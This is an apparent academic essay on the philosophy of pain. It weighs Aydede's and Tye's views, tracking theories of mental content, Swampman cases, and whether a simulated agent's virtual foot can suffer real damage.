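To defend the second premise, Aydede considers what would follow if the pain in John's leg were a torn tendon. John would have no pain if he had the same excruciating experience without the tear, and he would still have pain if a perfect anaesthetic removed the experience but left the tear. Both results conflict with what people mean by "pain". Aydede had suffered from sciatica for six years when he wrote the paper. Doctors had told him that his right leg was fine and that the trouble was in his lower spine, but it was still true that he felt a burning pain in his leg. He adds that even if every pain anyone had ever felt had come from a glitch in the nervous system, none of their reports of pain would have been false.

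The first premise has exceptions. Someone looking at a stereogram, a flat picture that appears to have depth, may tell an experimenter that she sees a red cube even though she knows there is no cube. Park denies both that people always withdraw perceptual reports when faced with counterevidence and that they never withdraw reports of pain. Aydede's answer to the stereogram example is that such reports are unusual for sight, whereas a report of pain never depends on the state of the body part.

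He is probably right about sight, but other senses are less clear. A person with tinnitus says she hears a ringing, and keeps saying so after learning that nothing is ringing. If most of the ringing people heard were tinnitus, they might well report ringing the way they now report pain, even though they could still learn about real bells by hearing them. How people report what they sense may therefore depend partly on how often that sense misleads them.

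Aydede also considers the suggestion, which he credits to David Chalmers and Kirk Ludwig, that the whole argument is about words. Without any change in eyes, nerves or brains, one could invent a verb like "see" that also applies to people who hallucinate, and a verb like "feel" that applies only when there is real damage. Aydede replies that the difference between the existing verbs is not arbitrary, because the words people have reflect what they need to know and how they respond to their experiences. But he does not claim that it would matter much to metaphysics if pain were not perception. Tye could stop calling pain a form of perception and still say that its feel is its content, so Aydede needs a further argument to refute him.

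### The reply that the report is about an experience

Representationalists usually reply that when the amputee says she feels a cramp in her foot, she is reporting an experience that represents damage there. The truth of her report doesn't depend on whether the experience is accurate, so it remains true even though she has no foot, just as "she believes that the bank is open" remains true when the bank is closed. Aydede is sympathetic to this account of what makes pain reports true.

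One could try to save the claim that pain is perception by restricting it to accurate pains. On this view, someone with a cut hand perceives the cut, while the amputee is in a different kind of state that she cannot tell apart from perception. Aydede objects that people count both states as pain without hesitation, and that this view cannot say what the two have in common. Someone with a cut hand would not think her report of pain mistaken if the hand had been healthy. Tye avoids the problem by saying that both pains have the same kind of content.

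Tye's version of the reply relies on his two uses of the word "pain". Block objects to using the word for a bodily quality, because a world with nobody to feel anything could contain tissue damage but not pain. Tye's answer, which Aydede quotes, is that damage is not pain unless a pain experience represents it. This answer also covers the surgeon's incision in an unconscious patient. For the same reason, Tye denies that "Samantha feels pain in her toe" implies that she feels tissue damage in her toe.

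This deals with unfelt damage but not with pain in a healthy limb. When heart trouble makes a man's arm hurt, the arm has no damage for the word "pain" to apply to. Tye says the man's experience represents only that there is some damage in an arm, and is not about any particular damage. If so, the word "pain", in the use that is supposed to name a bodily quality, names nothing in his arm. It only expresses what his experience represents.

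Block also challenged representationalists to state the content of bodily sensations, demanding that they "put up or shut up" (quoted in the course handout *bodily sensations 2*, 2009). Tye responds by matching kinds of pain with kinds of damage, but Aydede doubts that this answer fits the concepts people acquire from pain.

### Why the word would fasten on the experience

Someone who sees a ripe tomato usually thinks that it is red. She applies the concept of red to the tomato rather than to her experience, so she is wrong if the tomato is actually white and under a red lamp. Aydede calls this a labelling use of the concept. If pain experiences inform people about damage, one would expect people to apply the concept of pain to the damage in the same way. But a sincere judgement that there is a pain in the foot is correct whenever the person has the right experience, whatever the state of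 the foot. Aydede thinks that an experience counts as perception only if the concepts it gives rise to have labelling uses. He argues that strong representationalists should accept the same condition for any experience whose feel they identify with its content.

They could answer that pain is so awful that it draws people's interest from the body to the experience. Aydede imagines that seeing red became awful. People might begin to use "red" for the experience, and an unseen red would come to sound as absurd as an unfelt pain. It seems the experience could still represent the colour of surfaces. Aydede replies that Tye cannot explain the concept of pain this way. For Tye, the awfulness is part of the content, because pain represents damage as bad, so the awfulness should direct people's interest to the damage.

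There may be a better explanation that doesn't depend on awfulness. Anyone can check whether a tomato is red by looking at it, but for most of history nobody could check whether there was damage inside an aching back. A word whose correct use depended on that damage would have been hard to teach and use. The sufferer and those looking after her could still talk about whether it hurt, which would explain why the word "pain" came to refer to the experience even if the experience represents damage. This is a guess about how the concept developed, but Aydede needs some reason to think that no such explanation works.

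Tye's own reply, to an earlier version of the objection, is less helpful. He says the process is the same in both cases. A person who is aware of red can judge that she is having an experience of red, and a person who is aware of tissue damage can judge that she is in pain. The only difference he finds is that the concept of an experience of red contains a concept of what the experience represents, and the concept of pain does not. But Aydede wants this difference explained.

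### Whether pain gives anyone a concept of damage

In *Is Pain Representational?*, Aydede gives an argument that does not depend on what counts as perception. He claims that an experience represents simple sensible qualities, such as colours and tastes, only if people acquire concepts of those qualities from it and apply them directly on its basis. People acquire the concepts of sweet and salty by tasting, for example, and can misapply them. For pain he coins the word "painy", which applies to a toe if and only if it hurts. If this concept attributed damage, a man who judged his toe painy after a long run would be wrong whenever the toe was undamaged, but nobody treats his judgement as false. Aydede concludes that pain gives people no such concept of damage, and therefore does not represent damage. He says the same about itches, tickles and orgasms.

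He considers whether people should change their concept and identify pains with disturbances. He thinks they probably could not, because the way the mind processes signals of harm does not produce such a concept. They would also gain nothing, because they can already talk about disturbances.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that links representation to concepts, which Aydede does not fully defend. His main reason for it is that what an experience represents must depend on the information a creature can extract from it to guide thought and behaviour. But a dog that licks a cut paw and keeps its weight off it is responding selectively to the paw, and this kind of response helps only if the paw is injured. Since Aydede explicitly counts behaviour as well as thought, pain could meet his standard for representing damage even in a creature with no word for pain or damage.

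People do withdraw some thoughts about damage. For example, a cook who touches a hot pan might think "I've burned myself", then change her mind when she sees no mark. Aydede could say that she infers the burn from the pain, or that she did not acquire the concept of a burn from pain alone. The evidence about the word "pain" cannot settle whether either claim is true. It shows that people do not use the word to label damage, but pain might still represent damage through the other thoughts and actions it leads to.

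### Hill's view that pain is the bodily condition

According to Aydede, Christopher Hill holds that pain is a disordered condition of a body part, an identification Aydede thinks nobody should make. On Hill's view, an experience prompts people to apply the concept of pain, but the concept refers to tissue damage. Hill also thinks that the common concept conflates two notions of pain. In his later paper, Aydede writes that Alex Byrne is the only philosopher in history who has identified pains with bodily disturbances, although Aydede had earlier attributed this view to Hill.

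If Hill is right, pain is much more like the discoloration on the hand, in that people can hallucinate it. The amputee would be hallucinating pain, because there would be none in her missing foot. In the handbook chapter *Pain: Perception or Introspection?*, Aydede invites anyone tempted by this view to tell a heart patient that there is no pain in his left arm. A doctor can correctly tell him that nothing is wrong with the arm, but that is a different claim. Aydede also finds it mysterious how the concept of pain could have come to refer to damage when people apply it according to their experiences.

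Even if one accepted the identification, it would help little with phantom pain. Hill would only have reserved the word "pain" for something the woman lacks. She would still be having an experience that hurts, and a theory would still have to explain what makes it hurt.

### What people say when researchers ask

Aydede calls his claim about the ordinary concept of pain empirical. In 2009 he relied on at least ten years of informally questioning students and colleagues. Since 2015 he and Adam Shriver have collected nearly 300 anonymous questionnaires from pain scientists, clinicians and other health professionals. Aydede reports that they found no evidence that the respondents equate a pain in a body part with a physical disturbance there. But these professionals are the group least likely to say the two are the same, because their field officially defines pain as an experience, and a note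 to earlier versions of the definition explicitly separates pain from whatever stimulates the nerves.

Research on lay people seems to point the other way. Radden (2021), in *Imagined and delusional pain*, describes studies in which researchers gave participants scenarios and concluded that people tend to think "pain hallucinations are possible". Radden calls the findings mixed and questions the design and the choice of participants. Kevin Reuter, Justin Sytsma and colleagues concluded from their own surveys that ordinary speakers strongly prefer to think of pain as bodily. Aydede replies that everyone thinks of pain both as bodily and as an experience, and that the story and question used can bring out either. He also criticises these researchers for assuming that the two ways of thinking are incompatible, and so treating evidence for one as evidence against the other.

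"Hallucinated pain" could describe someone who hurts although nothing is wrong with her body, which nearly all parties to the dispute allow, or someone who seems to hurt but does not. Radden argues that people cannot imagine pain in a way that would make sense of the second case. Someone who imagines catching a flying knife can picture the blade and the blood, and may wince, but either she feels pain or the imagined scene contains none. Unless a survey separates the two meanings, a majority who say that hallucinated pain is possible might agree with Park that pain can misrepresent the body without thinking that anyone could be wrong about whether she hurts.

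### Aydede's alternative

Aydede's account develops the view that a person who sees blue senses "bluely". He explains it with a chart of a lake, on which each position refers to a place in the lake, and the colours and marks there attribute depths, currents or rocks to that place. He suggests that pain uses a map of the body in a similar way. One part of the map refers to the elbow, and a mark there makes the person feel a pain in her elbow. Because each mark has a position, the account avoids the problem that Frank Jackson raised for the older view.

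Unlike the marks on the chart, the marks for pain attribute no genuine property to the place. Aydede compares this to an alchemist's apprentice pointing at steam and saying "this is phlogiston". The apprentice refers to the steam, but there is no property of being phlogiston for him to attribute to it. For Aydede, an elbow has a pain in it if and only if the map refers to the elbow and marks it in this way. The pain is then in the elbow and also depends on the mind, as people ordinarily suppose. Because the mark does not represent damage, a pain in a healthy elbow involves no mistake.

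On Aydede's account, the man with heart trouble has a pain in his arm, because the map successfully refers to the arm. In phantom pain, the mark is there but the map fails to refer to a body part. The amputee's pain can feel like an ordinary cramp, because the feel depends on the mark. But no foot of hers has the property of being marked, so it is doubtful that she has a pain in her foot in the sense that the man has a pain in his arm. Tye also distinguishes these cases, but he counts both as misrepresentation. Aydede's account fits the uncertainty he found when he asked people whether a pain in the hand requires a hand.

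Aydede concedes that one could keep the map and say that the marks attribute damage. Pain reports would still be true, but many pains would be inaccurate. He says he could accept that result, though he finds it unsatisfying. This view is a form of weak representationalism, because the way pain feels would still come from the marks themselves.

Tye and Aydede agree that someone can feel pain in a missing body part. But phantom pain alone does not show that representing damage is what makes a state pain, because Aydede can explain it with a mark that attributes nothing. He grants that such marks sometimes signal real damage when conditions are right, but doubts that this is enough for them to represent damage, whereas Tye thinks that normally tracking damage is enough.

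## How a state comes to represent damage, and when it can misrepresent it

Tye needs his claim about tracking for more than answering Aydede. If the way a pain feels is its content, then whatever gives a brain state its content also makes it hurt. A strong representationalist therefore has to explain how a state in someone's head comes to be about damage in her foot. He cannot say that the state is about damage because it feels like pain, since he is using the content to explain the feeling.

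A good explanation would also help to settle which creatures feel pain. The mapping problem, as Bourget and Mendelovici call it, is the task of predicting which experiences go with which physical states. They give comatose patients, electronic circuits and ants as cases where people want an answer. They think the best reason to connect feeling with tracking may be that it is hard even to imagine another general rule for predicting experiences, though they doubt that the tracking rule is right.

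### Three tracking theories

A state tracks something if it detects it, correlates with it or carries information about it. But a state cannot represent everything it tracks. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that a migrating bird may find Florida using a state that responds to the earth's magnetic field, so the state tracks both Florida and the field. And if a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong, a difficulty philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose someone sees an overweight horse in the distance and takes it for a cow. If her "cow" state represents all its causes, it represents something like "cow or overweight horse", and she has made no mistake.

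Tracking theorists solve it by singling out certain circumstances and holding that only what a state tracks in those circumstances fixes its content. They disagree about which circumstances these are:

- Tye holds that a state S of a creature represents that P if and only if the following is true: if optimal conditions obtained, S would occur in the creature when and only when P was the case, and it would occur because P was the case.
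- Dretske holds that a state represents a property F if and only if it has the function of indicating F. In the case of experiences, he thinks, this function comes from evolution.
- Ruth Millikan holds that a state represents whatever condition had to hold in the environment of the creature's ancestors for their use of the state to help them survive.

Millikan's definition is about representation in general, but a strong representationalist could adopt it as an account of the content of pain.

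A thermometer illustrates Tye's definition. When it works properly, the mercury stands at the 20-degree mark when and only when the air is at 20 degrees, and because it is. If the tube has a bubble in it, the mercury may stand at that mark in a cold room. The reading is then wrong, because a properly working thermometer would give it only if the air were at 20 degrees.

Much depends on what "optimal" means. Mendelovici reads Tye as holding roughly that conditions are optimal when the state helps the creature that has it survive or flourish. Tye's later paper with Brian Cutter, discussed in *On the Content and Character of Pain Experience* (Gray 2019), defines them as the conditions for which natural selection, or a similar process in the individual's development, designed the system. The later definition therefore depends on the system's history rather than on what is useful to the creature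 now.

Dretske's definition allows for error because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, gives the examples of a diseased kidney, which still has the function of cleaning the blood, and a broken fuel gauge, which still has the function of indicating how much fuel is left.

Unlike Dretske, Millikan looks at how a creature uses a state rather than at what triggers it. Hill describes a state in a frog's visual system that occurs whenever a small dark object, even a painted pellet on a thread, moves across the frog's view. The state makes the frog shoot out its tongue. If the state represents what triggers it, it represents a small, dark, moving thing, and it represents the pellet correctly. But shooting out the tongue helped the frog's ancestors only when the object was food, and if the state represents food, it misrepresents the pellet.

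Millikan's theory also does not require a state to be accurate most of the time. In her example, a beaver slaps its tail on the water to signal danger. Beavers often do this when there is no danger, but the slap still represents danger.

### How a phantom pain comes out as an error

The woman who feels a cramp in her missing left foot is in a brain state that, in people with two feet, goes with something wrong in the left one.

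Tye can say that conditions are not optimal, because the surgeon cut the nerves that ran to her foot. If they were optimal, the state would occur only when and because the foot was in trouble, so that is what it represents. For Dretske, the state has kept its function, as a fuel gauge would if a mechanic took out the tank. If the needle then stood at a quarter full, it would be wrong, even though there was no tank. Millikan would look at what the cramp makes the woman do, such as try to rest or rub the foot. These responses helped her ancestors when something was wrong with a foot, and nothing is wrong with a foot now. On Millikan's theory, the state could be false even if the nervous system was working as it should and just produced pain too readily.

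In each case, the cramp is an error only by comparison with other occasions, either past ones in her ancestors' lives when the state accompanied damage, or hypothetical ones when it would. So a missing foot doesn't undermine the theory, because the state is linked to a kind of damage that many other feet have had.

A state that never had any link with damaged flesh does not represent damaged flesh, so it cannot misrepresent it either. Similarly, a fuel gauge cannot be wrong about tyre pressure, because nothing connects its needle with the tyres even when the gauge works perfectly.

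This limits what phantom pain can show about the agent whose simulated foot was crushed by a simulated rock. If the agent's states have only ever tracked changes in a simulation, and nobody designed them to do anything else, then on these theories they aren't about flesh, so the agent isn't hallucinating an injury to flesh as the amputee does. A representationalist who thinks the agent is in pain has to argue that the changes its states track are damage of the relevant kind.

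### Whether pain could always be wrong

Mendelovici thinks tracking theorists tie error too closely to things going badly. She argues that a state could be wrong in the same way nearly every time it occurs and still work well. She calls this reliable misrepresentation, and compares it to an exam that gives each student about the same score every time but doesn't measure what it is meant to. A state reliably misrepresents a property if it represents things as having the property, most or all of those things lack it, and the state would make the same mistake again in similar circumstances. Colour experience may be an example. Some philosophers think nothing has the colours people see, although people see the same colours in the same objects day after day.

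Hallucinations are different because they do not occur reliably in response to things outside the person. Illusions do, but they are exceptions in a system that is mostly accurate. The woman's cramp is not a case of reliable misrepresentation, even if it comes back every evening for forty years, because states of that type are mostly accurate in people who have feet.

Mendelovici's argument against tracking theories is that reliable errors are useful. Even if no car is really red, someone who always sees her car as red can find it in a car park. If nothing is really sweet or bitter, an animal that tastes sugar as sweet and poisons as bitter will still eat the right things. But if a state represents what it tracks when it helps its owner survive, the driver's "red" state represents a certain way of reflecting light, because that is what it tracks when it helps her. The state is then accurate,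 so this theory rules out the error by definition.

The same argument applies to theories based on ancestors, because a reliable error would have helped the ancestors too. The one exception is that if the ancestors' state tracked one property and the environment later changed, the descendants could go on representing the old property while tracking a new one. A brain moved from a living body to a simulated one might be in this position. But Mendelovici points out that the error would not last, because as later generations benefited from tracking the new property, their states would come to represent it.

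She gives two reasons why a theory of representation should allow for reliable errors. The first is that such errors explain some patterns of behaviour. People can recognise a dictionary in the dark by how heavy it feels, but they may wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. A natural explanation is that they experience weight as a property of the book alone, although they are tracking a relation between the book and the earth. The second reason is that nobody should be able to discover that colours exist merely by noting that experiences of colour are useful, just as one would have to look for Bigfoot to find out whether it exists.

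In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2013), Artiga defends theories that base content on biological function. He argues that they allow for most cases of reliable misrepresentation, that the remaining cases are no objection, and that the theories do not imply a problematic view about whether colours exist. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016), Mendelovici replies that Artiga has accepted her main claim, because he agrees that his theory excludes "clean" cases, where the only thing wrong is that the state is false, and denies only that this is a problem.

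The dispute bears on Tye's assumption that pain experiences do not involve a massive error. His theory of content nearly guarantees this, because pain is useful and, on his theory, useful states are accurate in the conditions that make them useful. Mendelovici's argument gives a reason to doubt that guarantee, since a state may be useful without being accurate. If pain mistakenly attributed to a burned finger a simple hurtful quality that no finger has ever had, people would still snatch their hands from the fire.

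Tye has to reply that pain attributes no such quality, and that what seems to be a hurtful quality is really damage. Such replies face what Bourget and Mendelovici call the mismatch problem, because the painfulness of a pain does not seem at all like a physical property of a finger. A tracking theorist can answer that people think of damage in two very different ways, one drawn from experience and one from medicine, and mistake these for thoughts about two properties. This fits Tye's view that introspection does not reveal which quality pains represent. The objection is also less threatening for pain than for colour in one respect. Nobody doubts that bodies get damaged, so saying that pain represents damage does not prove the existence of anything controversial.

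### Whose history counts

The woman with the cramp used to have a foot, and so did her ancestors, so in her case it makes no difference whose history fixes the content of her pain. That question matters for the few people who report pain in a body part they never had.

If people born without a body part inherited the relevant state, Dretske and Millikan can appeal to ancestors who had that part. But in an earlier book Dretske also described how a state could get its function within one lifetime. In this account, which Mendelovici summarises, some feature of the world causes an internal state, the state leads to behaviour that brings a reward, and the reward strengthens the link between the state and the behaviour. The state then has the function of indicating that feature. On this account, a woman born without a foot could not acquire a state with the function of indicating damage there,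 because such damage must at some point have caused the state. If a pain's feel is its content, she also could not have a pain that feels just like a pain in the foot.

Some researchers think people learn their body image rather than inherit it, so a theorist may not be able to explain a state's function by evolutionary history alone. To combine evolution with learning, Hill suggests that a mechanism has the derived function of doing something if it was produced by an inherited mechanism whose function is to produce mechanisms that do that kind of thing. Evolution might have given people a capacity to form states that register damage in parts of their bodies. If that capacity formed a state for a finger that never grew, the state could have the function of registering damage in that finger without ever having done so.

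Tracking theorists also have a simpler explanation of congenital phantoms. Mendelovici notes that they can let complex representations get their content from simpler parts. If one element of a pain represents the kind of damage and another represents the place, then someone born without a foot could have acquired the damage element through injuries to the rest of her body. Only the place would need a separate explanation, which makes congenital phantoms much less of a problem. But this explanation does not work for an agent that has never had a living body, because it could not have acquired the damage element through injuries to its own flesh.

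### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. Suppose this duplicate, Swampman, steps on a thorn. His foot bleeds, his brain enters the state that Davidson's would have entered, and he yells and hops about. It seems obvious that his foot hurts.

Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. If content depends on evolution, as it does for Millikan and in Dretske's account of experience, then none of his states represents anything, and a strong representationalist who accepts either theory must conclude that the thorn doesn't hurt him. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that, in an informal survey, this case was the main reason the author's colleagues hadn't adopted such theories. The paper also mentions the possibility that Swampman has phenomenal states but no other mental states. Strong representationalists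 have to reject that possibility, because they hold that a state without content has no feel.

Tye does better if optimal conditions are those in which a state helps the creature that now has it. Swampman's state helps him when his foot is damaged, so it represents damage. On the version Tye gives with Cutter, however, it is hard to see how Swampman's states could have any content when he first steps on the thorn, since neither natural selection nor his own development has designed anything in him.

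Basing content on what a state tracks now also creates a problem. Ned Block imagined a planet, Inverted Earth, where grass is red and ripe bananas are blue. Someone takes a traveller there in her sleep and puts a device in her optic nerve that reverses the colours again, so she notices no change. After enough time, the state that used to track red will track green. If content depends on what her states now track, her experience of a tomato should eventually change, yet it seems she could live there for the rest of her life without noticing any difference. Theories based on evolution avoid this result, because her states keep the functions they had on Earth.

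Tye tried to define optimal conditions so that a person and her swamp duplicate would share them. The course handout *Inverted Earth* (2009) reports that Block replied by imagining Swampman taking the same trip. A theorist could insist that the experiences do change, but would then, according to the handout, have to explain how. An experience of blue would presumably have to turn gradually into one of yellow without passing through the colours in between. Bourget and Mendelovici consider Tye's final account ad hoc.

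A swamp duplicate of the amputee would be even harder for Tye to explain. She feels a cramp in a left foot, but neither she nor any ancestor ever had a left foot, so it is unclear why optimal conditions for her should include one. Tye could again say that the damage element of her pain gets its content from the body parts she does have, but he would still have to explain how the cramp represents a place where no part of her has ever been.

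Millikan replies that Swampman does not belong in the discussion. She thinks scientists need kinds whose members are alike for a reason, so that what they learn about some members holds for others. People resemble one another because they share an evolutionary history, while Swampman resembles them by accident. On this view, he is not a human being and his states are not representations.

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, agrees that Swampman is not a counterexample but thinks the story can still illustrate how scientists reason. Neuroscientists sometimes remove a brain area to see whether an animal can still perform a task. If it can, the area was probably not needed. Richmond presents imaginary cases as a way to test explanations similarly. We imagine that a feature, such as an evolutionary history, is absent and ask whether the explanation works as well without it.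 If it does, the explanation does not depend on that feature.

Millikan's reply is reasonable as an answer to how cognitive scientists should define "representation", but much less satisfying as a claim about pain. Whether Swampman hurts does not seem to depend on which classification is useful to scientists, yet a strong representationalist has to let that classification settle whether he hurts. Unlike Swampman, the agent in the simulation has a history if someone designed it or it learned from experience, though that history does not involve flesh.

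### How well pain tracks damage

All these definitions leave open which property pain tracks. Coninx (2021), in *Strong representationalism and bodily sensations*, argues that it does not reliably track tissue damage, even if imminent damage counts. About 20% of people have persistent pain, and in many of them it comes from changes in the nervous system. Healthy people's muscles hurt during exercise long before the muscles are in danger of injury. An inflamed appendix can cause pain across the whole lower abdomen. The intensity of a pain also depends on more than the injury. People feel less pain when they can see their own body or have support from someone close to them, and more when they are anxious.

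The 20% figure is the least convincing part of this evidence. Coninx assumes that inaccurate pains should be rare exceptions, and she acknowledges that some representationalists will find this standard too demanding. Tye's definition is about optimal conditions, and he can deny that a nervous system altered by chronic pain meets them. But exercise, anxiety and the company of other people are part of any healthy life. The only obvious reason to call them less than optimal is that they produce pain that does not match the damage. Tye cannot use that reason without assuming that pain represents damage, which the optimal conditions were supposed to establish.

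As the comparison with smoke alarms suggested, a theorist who relies on biological function can tolerate many more false alarms. Coninx objects that this approach suits reflexes that take little effort, such as blinking, whereas pain takes over attention, limits movement and causes distress. This objection is not decisive, since Coninx herself notes that people with pathological pain are more likely to survive than people who cannot feel pain at all.

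Her other objection is stronger. Unlike a false fire alarm, many pains without matching damage are useful. A runner can judge from her aching legs how hard she is working, and someone with intestinal pain may relieve the spasm by warming the whole abdomen. If these pains help when there is no damage at the place that hurts, then, by Millikan's own standard, damage at that place is not the condition that makes them useful. A representationalist might say that pain first evolved to indicate damage and acquired its other uses later. Coninx replies that this would require a separate development for each of the many influences on pain. She adds that even fish have an opioid system, which in mammals is one reason pain does not match damage exactly.

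One could instead say that pain represents damage or exertion or a nerve disorder, and so on. Coninx objects that this gives up on finding one condition that explains why pain feels the way it does. Gray reports that Tye rejects such lists for another reason, which is that a pain can be caused by one item or another on the list but not by the list itself.

Coninx also considers the idea, based on Hill's earlier work, that pain represents harm, meaning whatever impairs the organism's proper biological functioning. The same cut may do more harm in a dangerous place than in a safe one, so a difference in how much it hurts need not be an error. But itches and hunger also go with some sort of harm. If they represent the same thing as pain, a strong representationalist has to say they feel the same as pain, and they clearly don't.

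### Gray's case for intense stimuli

Gray accepts Cutter and Tye's definition but argues that they misapply it. A candle held under your forearm hurts before it burns you. Nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to harmful stimuli, react directly to very intense heat or pressure. In good conditions, the pain occurs when and only when such a stimulus acts on the arm, and because it does. So by the definition, the pain represents an extremely intense stimulus, not damage. Gray adds that a warning of such a stimulus is more useful than news of an injury, because it comes while the person can still prevent the injury.

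The definition requires the pain to occur because of what it represents. The heat can cause the pain, but a burn that has not happened yet cannot, so it would not help a defender of Tye to reply that the pain represents impending damage.

Gray has more difficulty with pain that continues after the candle is gone. The burn has damaged the nociceptors, so he thinks conditions are no longer optimal. He compares this pain to seeing stars after a blow to the head. Someone who sees stars can infer that something has happened to their eyes, but they don't see it happen. On his view, some pain from an existing injury is therefore a misrepresentation, although such pain is usually considered accurate.

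Gray limits this result by pointing out that injury makes nearby nociceptors more sensitive. Someone with a sprained ankle feels pain when she puts weight on it, although the same weight would not hurt a healthy ankle. Gray says her pain accurately represents pressure that is too intense for the ankle in its present state. He suggests that when an injury hurts continuously, the pain may be a side effect of swelling and other healing processes. He concedes that some headaches and stomach aches seem to need a different explanation.

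Gray's account works best for brief pains with an external cause. It is less plausible for a burned hand that throbs all night, because it implies that the throbbing either misrepresents the hand or is accurate only because swollen tissue is pressing on a nerve. Hill's book suggests a compromise. He thinks the frog's state can represent both a small, dark, moving thing and food, because there is more than one legitimate kind of representation. Pain might likewise represent an intense stimulus in one sense and harm in another. But this would not suit a strong representationalist, who would have to say which of the two contents is the feeling.

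### Bodies that are not made of tissue

The amputee's cramp is inaccurate on any of these proposals, because her missing foot is not injured, disturbed or under great pressure, and it has no function to lose. The choice between the proposals matters much more for a body that contains no tissue.

Imagine a robot whose metal leg bends under a heavy load. An internal state tracks the bend and makes the robot take its weight off the leg. If pain represents tissue damage specifically, this state does not have the content of pain, because it has never tracked tissue damage and nobody designed it to. A strong representationalist would have to say that the robot is not in pain, though it might feel something else.

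If pain represents bodily disturbance, the robot has a better claim, since a bent leg is a disturbance in its body. But a new coat of paint also changes the leg, so the account must explain why the bend is a disturbance and the paint isn't. The obvious answer is that only the bend stops the leg from working properly. On this view, disturbance is loss of function, whatever the leg is made of, so the robot's case depends on where functions come from. Its leg has a function for the bend to impair if design or learning can provide one, but not if only natural selection can.

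Gray's proposal can similarly be read in two ways. A stimulus could count as intense because of the amount of energy involved or because it is more than the body can bear. His treatment of the sprained ankle favours the second reading, and there is also a limit to what a metal leg can bear.

The more general the content, the more easily a robot can have it, but the harder it is to call the resulting state pain. A low battery impairs a robot's functioning, as damage does, and as lack of food impairs an animal's. If the robot's damage state and low-battery state both represent only loss of function, a strong representationalist cannot say that one is like pain and the other like hunger. To distinguish them, the representationalist would have to add the kind of loss or its location in the body to the content, without referring to tissue again.

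The agent in the simulation has no tissue, and no physical heat or pressure acts on its foot. If pain represents any of these, the agent's state lacks the content required for pain, so the agent isn't in pain. If pain represents loss of function, the answer depends on whether a simulated foot has a function that a simulated rock can destroy.

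## Whether damage to a virtual body is real damage

Philosophers have debated whether the things in virtual worlds exist and what properties they have, mostly using cats, cars and apples as examples. The same questions arise for the foot that the simulated rock crushed. The foot belongs to a native agent, one that has only ever had a simulated body. The agent's state can represent the kind of damage that pain represents only if a simulated foot can be damaged in that way.

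### How a computer stores a body

The computer stores a model of the agent's body, which lists the parts and how they join. For each part it keeps variables such as position, angle and integrity, a number for how intact the part is. Rules update these variables many times a second. If the rock overlaps the foot, one rule calculates the force of the collision and lowers the foot's integrity, say, from 100 to 20. Another rule prevents any foot with integrity below 30 from bearing weight, so the agent falls over when it tries to walk. The program also sends a signal to the software that controls the agent, and the agent enters the state that makes it pull its leg free.

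The state in which an agent registers damage to its virtual foot is separate from the number that stores the foot's condition. If a bug sent the damage signal while the number was still 100, the agent would register a crushed foot although its foot was intact. An agent native to the virtual world could therefore be wrong about its own body, much as people can.

Programmers decide how much else happens. Juul's *Virtual Reality: Fictional all the Way Down* (2019) describes a tutorial for the game-building software Unity, in which the user shoots at targets with a laser. The program checks whether the user has clicked and whether a line from her viewpoint through the crosshair meets a target. It contains nothing that corresponds to light. In one second, a weak real laser emits about 3,000 photons for every calculation that Juul thinks a 2018 computer could do. A simulated foot might likewise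 be only a picture that turns red when a rock hits it, or it might include bones that bend and crack under stress.

### Whether the foot exists

David Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, argues that virtual objects really exist. On his view, virtual digitalism, the virtual foot is a digital object, roughly a data structure in the running computer. According to Fraser (2024), in *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, the simplest digital object is a bit, typically a transistor at a high or low voltage, and a data structure is an array of bits. So the foot is a physical thing, though it may be scattered across a chip and looks nothing like a foot.

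Chalmers's main argument concerns causal powers:

1. Virtual objects can affect users and other virtual objects.
2. Digital objects really have these powers, and nothing else does.
3. So virtual objects are digital objects.

The crushed foot makes the agent fall, for example, and what actually makes it fall is the number in the computer's memory.

Virtual fictionalists accept that the data structure exists but deny that it is the foot. They think the foot exists only in a fiction. McDonnell and Wildman (2020), in *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?*, base their version on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. Walton thinks of a novel as a prop in a game of make-believe, in which the words guide what the reader imagines. Similarly, McDonnell and Wildman think virtual reality equipment guides users to imagine objects that are not there.

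Koch, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, argues that the argument from causal powers does not refute fictionalism. Suppose two people dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out *The Lord of the Rings*. Gandalf and Frodo seem to affect each other, and only the actors really have the powers involved, but that does not make one of the actors Gandalf. Koch is right, because the argument works only if virtual objects have their powers in reality and not just in a story, and a fictionalist does not grant that.

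Chalmers accepts that some games involve fiction. In a passage Patrone quotes, he says that if an avatar plays the part of Gollum stealing the ring, the theft is fictional, but the avatar and its movements can still be real. Fraser adds that fictionalism misdescribes what playing a simple game is like. Most people who play Tetris seem to just see virtual blocks move, without imagining physical blocks falling through physical space.

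Fictionalism fits a native agent even less well, because the agent is not a headset user pretending to have a foot. The agent would fall over even if nobody was watching, so a fictionalist could not explain the fall by saying that the simulation invites its human audience to imagine a foot. Koch limits his fictionalism to temporary virtual reality and grants, for the sake of argument, that the objects in a perfect and permanent simulation would be real.

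### What "the avatar's leg is broken" means

For Chalmers, the claim that an avatar's leg is broken is true when the virtual leg, a digital object, is virtually broken. McDonnell and Wildman would presumably say that no leg is broken, although the game prompts players to imagine that one is. Koch favours object-fictionalism, the view that someone who makes the claim is really asserting that the world meets whatever condition makes it true in the fiction that the leg is broken. Here, the condition is that the computer stores the right number.

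Koch and Chalmers therefore largely agree about when the sentence is true, but disagree about whether the number amounts to a broken leg only within a fiction. This disagreement matters less for a tracking theorist, because if the agent's state represents what it tracks, it can represent the change in the data structure whether or not that structure is a foot. Fictionalists accept that this change is real, but neither they nor the digitalists settle whether it is damage.

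### Virtual properties

Digitalists have to explain how a data structure can have the properties that virtual objects seem to have. Declos's *Virtual properties* gives the example of a virtual apple. The apple looks red, but the data structure isn't red, since nobody can see it with the naked eye. If the apple is red and the data structure is not, they must be two different things.

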